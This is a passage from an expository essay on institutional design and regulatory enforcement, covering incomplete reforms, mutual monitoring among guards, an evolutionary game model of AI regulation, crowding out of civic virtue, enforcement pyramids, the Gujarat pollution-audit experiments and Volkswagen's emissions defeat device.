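A reform can also fail because of the people who carry it out. In *Incomplete Designs*, Reich (2016) calls a reform *incomplete* if it leaves further decisions to other institutions, and points out that most reforms do this, often relying on the same institutions the reformer distrusts. A law may use a vague standard that somebody has to interpret, or bind one agency but not another that shares the same power. It may also set a task without specifying how to do it. For instance, a prosecutor's office required to hand over evidence helpful to the defence must first train its staff and work out how to search its files.

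Reich accuses reformers of an "inside/outside fallacy", a term from Posner and Vermeule. When reformers diagnose a problem, they treat officials as fallible, but they assume that officials will carry out the solution without error.

Reich gives the example of the US Supreme Court's rules on *standing*, which determine who may bring a case. They help keep judges out of abstract and political disputes that other branches of government should settle. But judges apply these rules themselves, and critics say the justices often split over standing the same way they split over the underlying dispute. A judge who dislikes a legally strong claim would find it hard to justify rejecting it on its merits, but can use the rules to dismiss it without deciding whether it is right. Rules meant to restrain judges may therefore give them more power, although Reich accepts that they may still restrain judges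 on balance.

The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires police to tell arrested foreigners that they can have their consulate notified. It is meant to counter governments' tendency to favour their own people. To comply, US state and local governments have to retrain police and change court procedures, and they gain little from doing so. Over several decades, US states sentenced 51 Mexican nationals to death without telling them of this right. The International Court of Justice and the US president told the states to review the convictions. The states refused, and the Supreme Court held that they could. The states then executed several of the prisoners. The treaty did not specify who, if anyone, could make a state comply.

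Reich considers two extreme responses to this problem. The first is to ignore it, on the grounds that designers can't predict what every later official will do. Reich answers that these later decisions often determine whether a reform works. The second is to give up on institutional design, but any law has to give authority to somebody, so even a designer who gives up leaves some design in place.

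Reich's middle path is to find the decisions a reform leaves open and handle them in one of three ways. The designer can choose who makes them, for example by having outsiders draft a constitution. The designer can require better procedures for making them, such as a supermajority vote or review by a higher court. Or the designer can write a rule so precise that it leaves little to decide.

Each of these tools has limits. Treaty drafters can't choose which local official will retrain the police, and a review court needs procedures of its own. Precise rules are too rigid where cases differ in ways that matter. Precision also doesn't ensure obedience, as another of Reich's examples shows. The US Freedom of Information Act gives agencies twenty days to answer a request for records, so it is clear when an answer is late. Agencies routinely miss the deadline anyway, and courts rarely order them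 to meet it. Reich's tools can reduce the number of decisions a designer has to entrust to others, but somebody still has to make the agencies obey.

### Guards who watch one another

If every guard needs another guard, no number of guards is enough. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem in a satire about men who put their wives under guard. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. In the Nobel Prize lecture in economics *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argues that the chain of guards can end even if not everyone is as trustworthy as Glaucon supposed.

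Hurwicz argues that a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, does not necessarily enforce itself. Some economists say it does, but their models usually include only the moves that the rules allow. For example, bidders in a sealed auction may have no reason to change their bids, yet one of them could still bribe the auctioneer to open the other envelopes. Hurwicz calls the game with both legal and illegal moves the "true game", and says that enforcement succeeds if the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones.

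Some rules need hardly any human enforcement, such as one backed by a device that slashes the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Other rules hold because of people Hurwicz calls *intervenors*, who won't act corruptly themselves and have enough power or standing to discourage others. Selfish people can also make enforcers obey the rules. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting that led to arrests. They may have acted mainly to advance their careers and avoid blame for the corruption. Hurwicz doesn't name the agency and offers the case as casual observation, so it shows only that this can happen.

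Hurwicz also suggests arranging the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz says the circle works if watching people makes them honest, but that assumption is in doubt. The theory of repeated games, which is about people who deal with one another repeatedly, gives a reason why watching might make them honest.

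Suppose each guard's post is worth $10,000 a year more than the guard could earn elsewhere. A thief offers one guard $30,000 to neglect the job once, either by leaving the treasure unwatched or by ignoring another guard's neglect. The guards refuse to work with anyone who neglects the job, so a guard who does so loses the post for good. A guard who keeps working with someone who neglected the job has neglected it too.

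Let *g* be the gain from neglecting the job once and *L* the loss in every later year. Let *d* be the weight a guard puts on next year compared with this year, which is below 1 because people are impatient and may not keep the job. The total future loss is

*dL* + *d*²*L* + *d*³*L* + … = *dL*/(1 − *d*),

so a guard does the job if *g* ≤ *dL*/(1 − *d*).

If *d* is 0.9, the future loss is $90,000, so the guard refuses the $30,000. Guard 1 behaves for fear of guard 2, who behaves for fear of guard 3, who behaves for fear of guard 1. This works even if none of them is honest and nobody has authority over them all.

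### When the circle fails

If *d* is 0.5, the future loss falls to $10,000 and the guard takes the bribe. The circle works only if *d* is at least 0.75, and frequent turnover can easily push *d* below that level. A guard who values next year's money at 95% of this year's, but has only a 60% chance of still being in the post, has a *d* of 0.57 and stands to lose about $13,000.

A fixed retirement date has a similar effect. When *d* is 0.9, a guard with four years left would lose about $31,000 by taking the bribe, so he refuses it, but a guard with three years left would lose about $24,400, so he accepts. If all three guards retire on the same date, they all become open to bribery at the same time. Staggered terms would help, and so would a pension that a guard forfeits for neglecting the job.

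These figures assume that someone always notices neglect. If guard 2 has only a 30% chance of noticing what guard 1 did, the expected loss with a *d* of 0.9 is $27,000, which is less than the bribe. Guard 2 may also stop looking, because a guard who never looks reports nothing, just like a guard who watches an honest colleague. One remedy is to stage occasional fake thefts and check whether the guard reports them. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that gives monitors a reason to look even when looking is burdensome and nobody else knows what they see.

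Collusion is a greater danger than the bribery of a single guard. If *d* is 0.9, the thief would have to pay more than $90,000 to corrupt guard 1 alone. But if all three guards agree to keep quiet, none of them loses their job, so the thief might bribe them all for $5,000 a year each. Supervising each other in a circle makes it easier for the guards to collude, and mutual supervision does the same for regulators.

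The town that owns the treasure could offer a reward to any guard who exposes the pact. But a guard who did so would give up $5,000 in every later year, so the guards keep quiet about the pact for the same reason they had been honest before it.

| Weight on next year (*d*) | Future loss from neglecting the job | Future loss from exposing the pact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.75 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
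| 0.8 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.9 | $90,000 | $45,000 |

With a bribe of $30,000 and a reward of $20,000, the guards resist a lone bribe only if *d* is at least 0.75, and one of them will expose a pact only if *d* is below 0.8. Rotating the guards more often breaks up pacts but also gives each guard less to lose. A reward above $45,000 would break the pact even when *d* is 0.9. But the town would have to pay that reward honestly, which again requires someone trustworthy outside the circle.

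The circle can also fail without any agreement among the guards. If each guard expects the others to ignore neglect, none has anything to fear, and all three may as well take bribes. Hurwicz says the same is true of law in general, since a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing from obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it.

A single intervenor can prevent this. If the others know that guard 3 will always report neglect, guard 2 has to report guard 1, so guard 1 has to watch the treasure. The designer still relies on somebody's goodwill, as Farrant said, but needs one honest guard instead of three.

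### Users who judge the regulator

In one of Hurwicz's examples, officials protect citizens from dangerous people, elected supervisors oversee the officials, and the citizens complete the circle because they can vote the supervisors out. People who use a regulated product may have a similar power if they can refuse to buy it.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) models this with three groups. Users decide whether to trust an AI system enough to use it, developers decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement. The model uses *evolutionary game theory*, in which people tend to copy others in the same role who are doing better, rather than calculate the best strategy.

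In one set of the paper's payoffs, a developer earns 4 when someone uses its system and pays 0.5 to make the system safe. A regulator spends 0.5 on enforcement, plus another 0.5 if it punishes an unsafe developer, who then loses 1.5. The regulator receives 4 in funding whenever someone uses the system. A user gains 4 from a safe system, while an unsafe one may bring a smaller gain or do harm.

In the basic version, the regulator gets its funding whether or not it enforces anything. Regulators that do nothing save money, other regulators copy them, and developers stop paying for safety. Larger fines don't help, because nobody imposes them. Users still adopt the technology, but only if unsafe systems are better than nothing.

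Alalawi and colleagues then add a government reward for regulators who catch unsafe developers. If the reward is worth 1.5 after subtracting the cost of punishment, and everyone uses the technology, regulators gain from enforcing the rules only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers, in turn, pay for safety only while more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. The result can be a cycle in which enforcement makes developers safer, regulators then catch too few offenders to justify the cost and stop enforcing, and developers become unsafe again.

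The cycle can end if users trust conditionally, meaning they avoid the technology when its regulator has a bad reputation. If all users do this, a regulator that does nothing earns nothing, while one that enforces the rules earns 3.5 (4 minus an enforcement cost of 0.5), even when nobody breaks them. Alalawi and colleagues find that when enforcement costs this little, conditional trust can lead to safe development and wide use, even if unsafe systems would harm users.

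Users don't have to inspect an AI system themselves, but before they decide whether to use it, they must be able to tell a regulator that does its job from one that doesn't, and know which systems the regulator has tested. Alalawi and colleagues therefore suggest creating a public register of AI models and having regulators publish their planned tests in advance. They also think academics and commentators can help by telling the public which regulators are effective.

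Conditional trust can still fail if enforcement costs too much or too few users would respond to a regulator's good record. If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator with a good reputation earns 4 − 5 = −1 and does better by doing nothing. Users who insist on a good regulator then go without the technology, even where an unsafe version would have been better than none. At the lower cost of 0.5, if there are no safe developers and no reward for catching unsafe ones, a regulator gains from enforcing the rules only when more than one user in seven would respond to a good record.

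Alalawi and colleagues derive these results from a simple model with payoffs they chose, and they leave testing its predictions against real behaviour to future research. The model also assumes that users learn the regulator's true reputation without effort or expense. If a rating organisation supplied that information, a developer could try to capture it, so the designer would need someone to watch the rating organisation too. *Trust or Check?* (2026) drops the assumption that users decide only once. It treats trust as a user's decision to check less often over repeated dealings with a developer, and concludes that checking must take little effort or expense, or companies can shift more and more risk onto their users.

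Users can put pressure on a regulator by refusing to use a product only if two further conditions hold. The regulator has to lose something when they refuse, which may not be true of an agency with a fixed budget from taxpayers. The people in danger also have to be the ones who decide whether to use the product. Bystanders who could be killed by a fast machine aren't the ones buying it, so the buyers may be content with a regulator that does nothing to protect bystanders.

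## Do rules written for bad actors make people behave worse?

Guards, investigators and second approvals take money and time, and strict rules block some good decisions. The economist Bruno Frey argues in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that laws written to stop knaves also weaken everyone else's civic virtue. He thinks a constitution has to be strict enough to deter exploitation but should still convey basic trust in citizens and politicians, who may otherwise lose their goodwill towards the state.

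Brennan and Buchanan, among others, argued that a designer should plan for bad officials because they do disproportionate harm. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) object that this argument takes the mix of good and bad officials as given. If the precautions turn good officials into bad ones, planning for bad officials will produce more of them.

Rules or payments that treat people as self-interested can weaken their willingness to do right, an effect economists call *crowding out*. A penalty may turn a duty into something people can pay to avoid. People may also see control as a sign of distrust and do less in response. Pay or suspicion may also change who applies for a job, even if nobody's character changes.

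### When a fine becomes a price

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay after closing time when parents picked up their children late. They introduced a fine for lateness in six of the centres. The number of late parents in those six roughly doubled, and it did not fall when the centres dropped the fine.

The usual explanation is that parents had felt they were imposing on the teacher, and the fine made them feel they were buying a service. But Gneezy and Rustichini also point out that a penalty can give people new information. Parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and the fine may have shown them that the consequences were mild. If so, their behaviour got worse even though they were no less considerate than before.

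*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) compares the Haifa fine with Ireland's small 2002 tax on plastic shopping bags, which was followed by a 94% fall in bag use within two weeks. The Irish government had run a large publicity campaign about the harm the bags did, and shoppers chose a bag deliberately and in public. In Haifa, nobody gave parents a reason for the fine, some were late through no fault of their own, and few other parents knew who was late. The comparison suggests that these differences matter, but Ireland had no control group, and the price alone may explain much of the fall.

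Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments with more than 26,000 participants in 36 countries. Crowding out was common, and the opposite effect, *crowding in*, appeared in about three in ten. The review probably overstates how often either effect happens in ordinary life, because the experiments used games about sharing and cooperation, where people have some public spirit to lose.

Their model separates the effect of having an incentive at all from the effect of its size. In a simplified version, a person's motive to contribute to a public project, beyond any direct benefit, is

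*s* + *v*(1 + *c* + *ms*),

where *s* is the payment per unit contributed and *v* is the person's public spirit when there is no payment. The presence of any payment changes public spirit by the proportion *c*, and each extra dollar changes it by *m*. Both are negative if there is crowding out, and without a payment the motive is just *v*.

Suppose *v* is 10, *c* is −0.3 and *m* is −0.02. A payment of 2 then lowers the motive from 10 to 8.6 (2 + 10 × 0.66), while a payment of 5 raises it to 11. Any payment below 3.75 leaves the motive weaker than no payment would. This matches an experiment in which people were less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing, but more willing for a moderate one.

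The loss is largest for people who cared most to begin with, since someone with no public spirit has none to lose. But crowding out doesn't always call for weaker incentives. If the designer in this example wants a total motive of 14, the payment has to be 8.75, rather than the 4 that would be enough without crowding out. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare the designer to a doctor who may raise the dose after finding that a drug is weaker than expected.

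An incentive can also crowd out public spirit and still work. In an experiment with 192 German students, a purely selfish player would have contributed 25 units to a common fund, and the average player contributed 37. With a large bonus for the highest contributor, those figures rose to 50 and 53. The bonus raised the average contribution but cut the public-spirited part, the amount above the selfish choice, from 12 units to 3.

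Moderate enforcement may be the worst kind. In *More Order with Less Law* (2001), Bohnet, Frey and Huck found in a laboratory experiment that people kept their contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was moderate. When enforcement is weak, people deal only with partners they trust, so being trustworthy is profitable. When it is moderate, they feel safe enough to deal with strangers, but the penalties are too small to make the strangers keep their contracts.

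Recent reviews express less concern about crowding out than the early studies did. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* concludes that incentives often succeed and are often worth their cost. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments in which 2,894 people who depend on natural resources made 44,540 decisions about conserving them. Payments increased conservation on average, and when the payments stopped, people did not conserve less than before. Vorlaufer and colleagues caution that weaknesses in the experiments make this result hard to generalize.

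### When people take control as distrust

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave an agent 120 points and let the agent transfer any number of them to a principal, who received double the amount. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a small minimum transfer. Many agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, and with low minimums the average transfer fell. If all agents were selfish, the minimum would have helped the principal, because they would have given nothing without it and exactly the minimum with it.

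Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. They again found that some people give less under control, but the loss was usually too small to undermine the incentive significantly. In a further test, 228 people received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. People may therefore resent control more when answering hypothetical questions than when their own money is at stake, which is a reason to be careful with surveys on the subject.

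The reaction also depends on who imposes the control. In *Control Aversion in Hierarchies* (2022), De Chiara, Engl and colleagues added a chief executive above the workers' direct supervisor and tested 197 people, mostly students. Workers transferred 29.8 points on average without control, 24.3 if the chief executive imposed a minimum of 5, and 22.4 if their direct supervisor did. The experimenters deliberately set a very low minimum, so the drop doesn't show that stronger controls would fail. Workers may react less to the chief executive because the executive's decision covers all of them, so nobody has to take it personally. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* similarly reports smaller hidden costs when control comes through impersonal rules.

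These results weaken Frey's objection to constitutions in particular. A constitution applies to everyone who ever holds an office, and an official has more reason to take offence at a suspicious supervisor than at a clause written fifty years earlier.

The effect of a control also depends on its purpose. In a trust game that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe, an investor sent money to a trustee, who decided how much to return. The investor could threaten a fine for returning too little. When investors used the threat to demand most of the gains, trustees returned 22% of what they could have kept, compared with 60% when investors chose not to threaten a fine. When the demand left trustees at least half the gains, the threat made little difference. Self-interest may explain part of the gap, because a selfish trustee would rather pay a fine than meet a very large demand.

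Control can also improve the behaviour it targets while damaging trust. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, had 244 agents do a tedious task. In some groups, the principal could decide that an agent who fell below a minimum would earn nothing. Agents worked harder under this control, even when the minimum was high, but in a later game they were less likely to trust the principal with any money. An algorithm that imposed the same minimum produced neither effect. A safety regulator may face a similar trade-off if strict inspections improve compliance but make firms less willing to report near misses voluntarily.

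### Who applies for the job

Rules can change the quality of officials without changing anyone's motives, because different jobs attract different people. Kornhauser made this point about patronage and civil service systems. High pay and good prospects may attract careerists, and rules that treat every official as a suspect may put off honest people who have other options.

Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, tested the effect of advertising career prospects when Zambia's government recruited health workers for a new position. They randomly assigned each district to recruitment that advertised either career opportunities or service to the community. The job was the same everywhere, so later differences in performance came from who had applied and been chosen, not from different rewards at work.

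The career message did attract applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but this difference appeared only among the less talented, most of whom the recruiters turned down. The additional applicants who had a real chance of being hired were more talented and equally public-spirited. In an earlier version of the paper, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2016) report that health workers recruited with the career message made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The published version reports a 25% decrease in child malnutrition.

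A designer therefore shouldn't judge a salary by the average applicant it attracts, because a selection panel that can recognise careerists can reject them. The result is less reassuring for jobs where nobody can measure public spirit or the panel itself is corrupt. The trial also tested an attractive offer, so it doesn't show whether suspicion drives honest people away.

### Large firms and senior officials

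Most of this evidence comes from students, parents and villagers making small decisions for themselves. A large manufacturer decides through committees, and the manager who breaks a rule may never pay the fine or feel insulted by it. Such a firm may have less public spirit to crowd out than a parent does, though its engineers may have plenty. The experiments cannot show whether the firm's motives or its engineers' motives matter more.

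A few cases involve organisations. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that fines meant to shorten hospital stays in Norway lengthened them instead, while a policy in England that relied on the pride and shame of hospital managers worked well. They also describe how, in December 2001, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a fifteen-day limit. The sick days firefighters claimed rose from 6,432 in one year to 13,431 in a later one. The increase looks like crowding out, but the commissioner had also cancelled their holiday bonuses in between, and there was no comparison group.

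Evidence on officials who take bribes is thinner still. In a laboratory game with 180 British students, Danila Serra compared no monitoring, auditing from above, and a system that also let citizens report corrupt officials. Auditing alone did not change how many "officials" demanded bribes, but those who did demanded larger ones. Fewer demanded bribes when citizens could also report them. The game is a weak guide to how a minister would respond, because students who play officials for an hour have no careers, parties or ministries to protect. None of these experiments randomly assigned real ministers to a strict or trusting constitution.

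### How many bad actors justify a control?

A designer can still work out when a control is worth its effect on good people. Let *p* be the proportion of bad firms and *H* the harm that each does. A control stops a share *s* of the bad firms, but each good firm responds by putting in less effort, at a cost to the public of *e*. Averaged over all firms, the control prevents harm of *psH* and loses effort worth (1 − *p*)*e*. It pays if

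*psH* > (1 − *p*)*e*, or *p* > *e*/(*sH* + *e*).

As an invented example, suppose *H* is $100,000, *s* is 0.6 and *e* is $5,000. The control pays if more than 5/65 of firms, or 7.7%, are bad. If it also costs $1,000 per firm to run, the threshold rises to 6/65, or 9.2%.

The same formula explains why weak controls do badly in the laboratory. A minimum transfer of 5 points gains only 5 from each selfish player. If each generous player responds by giving 10 fewer points, the minimum raises the average transfer only when more than two-thirds (10/15) of players are selfish. With the same reaction, a minimum of 20 would raise it when more than one-third are selfish.

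Frey's objection is more serious if control turns some good firms into bad ones. Let *k* be the share of good firms that turn bad, and suppose the control stops the same share *s* of them. Each good firm then costs the public *e* + *k*(1 − *s*)*H* on average, which replaces *e* in the formula. The table uses *k* = 5% and leaves out the cost of running the control.

| Harm per bad firm (*H*) | Proportion needed if good firms only reduce effort | Proportion needed if 5% of them also turn bad |
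|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| Extremely large | Near 0 | 3.2% |

When the possible harm is very large, lost effort hardly matters, but new bad firms still matter because each of them can cause the same disaster. A control that stopped 95% of bad firms instead of 60% would cut the bottom figure in the last column from 3.2% to about 0.3%. So a designer who fears both disaster and crowding out has a reason to use either a strong control or none. The experiments don't provide an estimate of *k* for regulated firms, and a designer who assumes it is zero is ignoring Frey's objection.

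### Designing for people who want to comply

A control can also make good people behave better. In a Japanese experiment that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite, students contributed more to a common fund after learning that others would face punishment for not contributing, even though they faced none. They apparently wanted to cooperate but feared being exploited. In Brennan and Buchanan's game, a small minority of cheats could make everyone cheat, so a penalty that deters the minority also protects everyone else's willingness to cooperate.

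*In defense of knavish constitutions* answers Frey directly, arguing that politics creates knaves under any constitution and that politicians develop more virtue with constraints than without them. If the first claim is right, Frey's trusting constitution would also produce knaves and would have fewer ways to stop them. But that would not mean every extra constraint helps.

In *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996), the philosopher Philip Pettit proposes that designers start with people who are inclined to comply, make it easy for them to keep doing so, and only then add penalties severe enough for knaves. He thinks most people usually act on what they take to be their duty, and consider their own interests only when those interests seem threatened.

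Pettit's first tool is *screening*, which changes who holds an office or what they can do there. A court can exclude a juror who knows the defendant, for example, without threatening the other jurors. An agency can keep an inspector away from a former employer, or give staff a safe way to report a superior. If screening isn't enough, the designer can add rewards and penalties that support people's sense of duty, such as public recognition or the disapproval of colleagues. The designer saves heavy penalties for the few who ignore everything else.

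In the formula, screening lowers *p*, and mild sanctions keep *e* and *k* small. But knaves have a strong incentive to pose as compliers. Pettit's reserve penalties protect the public only if someone can tell when to use them, and a captured regulator may never use them.

### The enforcement pyramid and firms that fake cooperation

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite turned a similar idea into a method for regulators in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their *enforcement pyramid* begins with persuasion, where regulators should do most of their work. If a firm doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's licence. If the firm starts complying, the regulator can move back down. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that firms resist regulators who always punish them and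 exploit regulators who only use persuasion. The possibility of severe penalties gives firms a reason to cooperate while the regulator is still trying to persuade them.

A firm can exploit this by breaking a rule until it is about to be punished, then complying. Suppose that breaking a safety rule saves a manufacturer $100,000 a quarter, and that the regulator has a 50% chance of discovering the violation each quarter. The first discovery leads to a friendly meeting, the second to a warning and the third to a fine. The manufacturer apologises at the meeting, promises new training and keeps breaking the rule. It complies only after the warning. On average, that takes four quarters, by which time it has saved $400,000 and paid nothing. If a period of good behaviour clears its record, it can then break the rule again.

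This manufacturer never reaches the fine, so a bigger fine won't stop it. The regulator could keep the record open, so that the next violation leads straight to a penalty. It could also make a warned firm pay back what it saved, although the regulator would have to know the amount. Or it could skip the lower steps at random. The manufacturer saves $200,000 on average between discoveries, so if each discovery has a 10% chance of leading directly to a fine, the fine has to be at least $2 million to cancel out the savings.

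Random fines would also hit honest firms that made a mistake, which is the kind of treatment Frey warns about. It may be better to reserve persuasion for firms that report a problem before an inspector finds it. An honest firm can do this easily, while a dishonest one has to give up the money it saved by breaking the rules. The regulator should also judge cooperation by unannounced product tests, since a firm can apologize and write training manuals without making its product safer.

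All of this assumes that the regulator wants to move up the pyramid. A regulator who sides with the industry can stay at the bottom for years and claim to be persuading firms. Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with firms, and the same right to take a firm to court. These groups can then escalate when the regulator won't, though firms may try to capture them as well.

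The pyramid is least suitable where the first violation can kill people. A firm that hides a fatal defect may do all its damage before the friendly meeting takes place, so the law should let the regulator start by ordering a halt to sales. The regulator can still explain its reasons and lift the order if tests show the product is safe.

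## What happened when auditors and inspectors were put to the test?

An enforcement pyramid works only if the regulator can tell which firms are breaking the rules. Regulators often get this information from private auditors, whom the firms usually choose and pay, so an auditor who reports violations may lose a client. Two experiments on factories in Gujarat, India, tested ways to get better information. One changed who chose and paid the auditors, and the other sent government inspectors more often.

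### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of the factories in the experiment had to hire a private firm to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the court's safeguards, auditors needed scientific qualifications, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports.

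Plants could buy a good result anyway. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. The team's companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), adds that many of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or closed their businesses because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit.

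The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The old system continued for 240 of them, and the researchers made four changes for the other 233.

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- They had engineering colleges repeat 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, called *back-checks*, usually within a couple of weeks.
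- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter only $700.

Back-checks at plants under the old system showed that auditors often reported pollution as within the legal limit when it was above it. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the back-checks. The reform cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

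Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors. The rules changed how the same firms behaved, which is encouraging for a designer who can't choose people's characters.

About six months after the last audits, the new system had also lowered average pollution at the plants by 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) One pollutant measure was *biochemical oxygen demand*, the amount of oxygen that waste uses up as it decays in water. For plants whose waste water got no further treatment elsewhere, a fall of that size in this measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

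The fall was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the board punished violations, which gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to worry about an honest audit. The board issued a closure warning or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases with readings up to 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% of cases with readings above ten times the limit.

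The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were real, because those plants had records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

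### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests the bonus helped, but everyone in that group became eligible at once, so something else could have caused the rise.

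Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, the auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If a lottery chooses the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the work, the auditor still has a reason to invent the readings. A higher fee alone would do little, because an auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client.

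The experiment also relied on the research team, an honest outsider that most governments lack, to run the lottery, raise the money and hire the back-checkers. A captured agency could rig the lottery or warn plants about back-checks, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the back-checkers might collude with the auditors over time. Separating the monitors makes bribery harder, as Laffont and Martimort argued, but someone still has to enforce the separation.

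India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that the new rules assign registered auditors to projects at random. A designated agency certifies and oversees the auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

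### More inspections, chosen at random

The second experiment tested government inspections. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised trials, reports that 481 of the 960 plants in the sample received extra inspections. Each of the 481 was guaranteed one extra visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. A lottery assigned the later visits, so the board's staff could not choose which plants received them.

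*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the extra visits roughly doubled the number of inspections but increased compliance only slightly. Some plants that would have been just above the limit ended up just below it, but pollution did not fall much overall.

The extra visits found many more plants at one or two times the limit, but no more plants at five or ten times the limit. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published by Microeconomic Insights, explains that the board was already visiting many of the worst polluters. Since the board punished only extreme violations, an average plant would have escaped punishment even if inspectors had come every day.

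The researchers then built a model of how the board chose plants to inspect. They estimated that half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. The inspectors' discretion was valuable because they had some idea which plants polluted more, even though their information was poor.

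The two experiments are slightly hard to reconcile. If the board already knew about many of the worst plants, it is less clear why better audits would have made those plants clean up. Perhaps a reliable report made punishment more likely, or perhaps the few extreme readings in the comparison group exaggerated the effect of the audits.

### Would a captured regulator use discretion the same way?

The threefold advantage comes from a model in which the board chooses inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible. A captured board might use the same freedom to avoid its friends' factories. The experiment gives some evidence that Gujarat's board did not do this, because random visits did not find many extreme polluters that the board had been avoiding. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because an inspector who wanted bribes would also visit the dirtiest plants, which have the most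 to hide.

A simple calculation shows how much distrust it would take to give up discretion. Suppose a random inspection reduces pollution by 1 unit and one that an honest regulator chooses reduces it by 3. Suppose also that a captured regulator's choices achieve nothing. If *q* is the chance of capture, discretion is better on average when

3(1 − *q*) > 1, or *q* < 2/3.

A designer who maximises expected value would therefore keep discretion unless the probability of capture were well above 50%. A designer who follows maximin would make every inspection random, because the worst outcome would then be 1 unit rather than 0.

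The designer could also make a share *x* of inspections random and let the regulator choose the rest. The regret is then 2*x* with an honest regulator and 1 − *x* with a captured one. These are equal when *x* is one-third, so the minimax-regret choice is to make one inspection in three random. The random visits would also regularly test the regulator's choices. If they kept finding extreme violators that the chosen visits missed, a court or legislature would have grounds to investigate. All of this assumes that whoever carries out the random visits reports honestly and that penalties follow, so a captured agency should not run them alone.

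### Volkswagen's defeat device

In Gujarat, plants and auditors agreed on audit dates in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls for the day. Volkswagen used software to do something similar during emissions tests. The US limits cars' nitrogen oxide emissions, and to show that they comply, carmakers run a car on rollers in a laboratory at a published sequence of speeds. Carmakers run most of these tests themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some.

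The EPA's September 2015 notice of violation describes how software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised an emissions test. It used steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched a laboratory test, the car ran its emissions controls fully. On the road, it weakened them and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Such a feature is a *defeat device* under US law.

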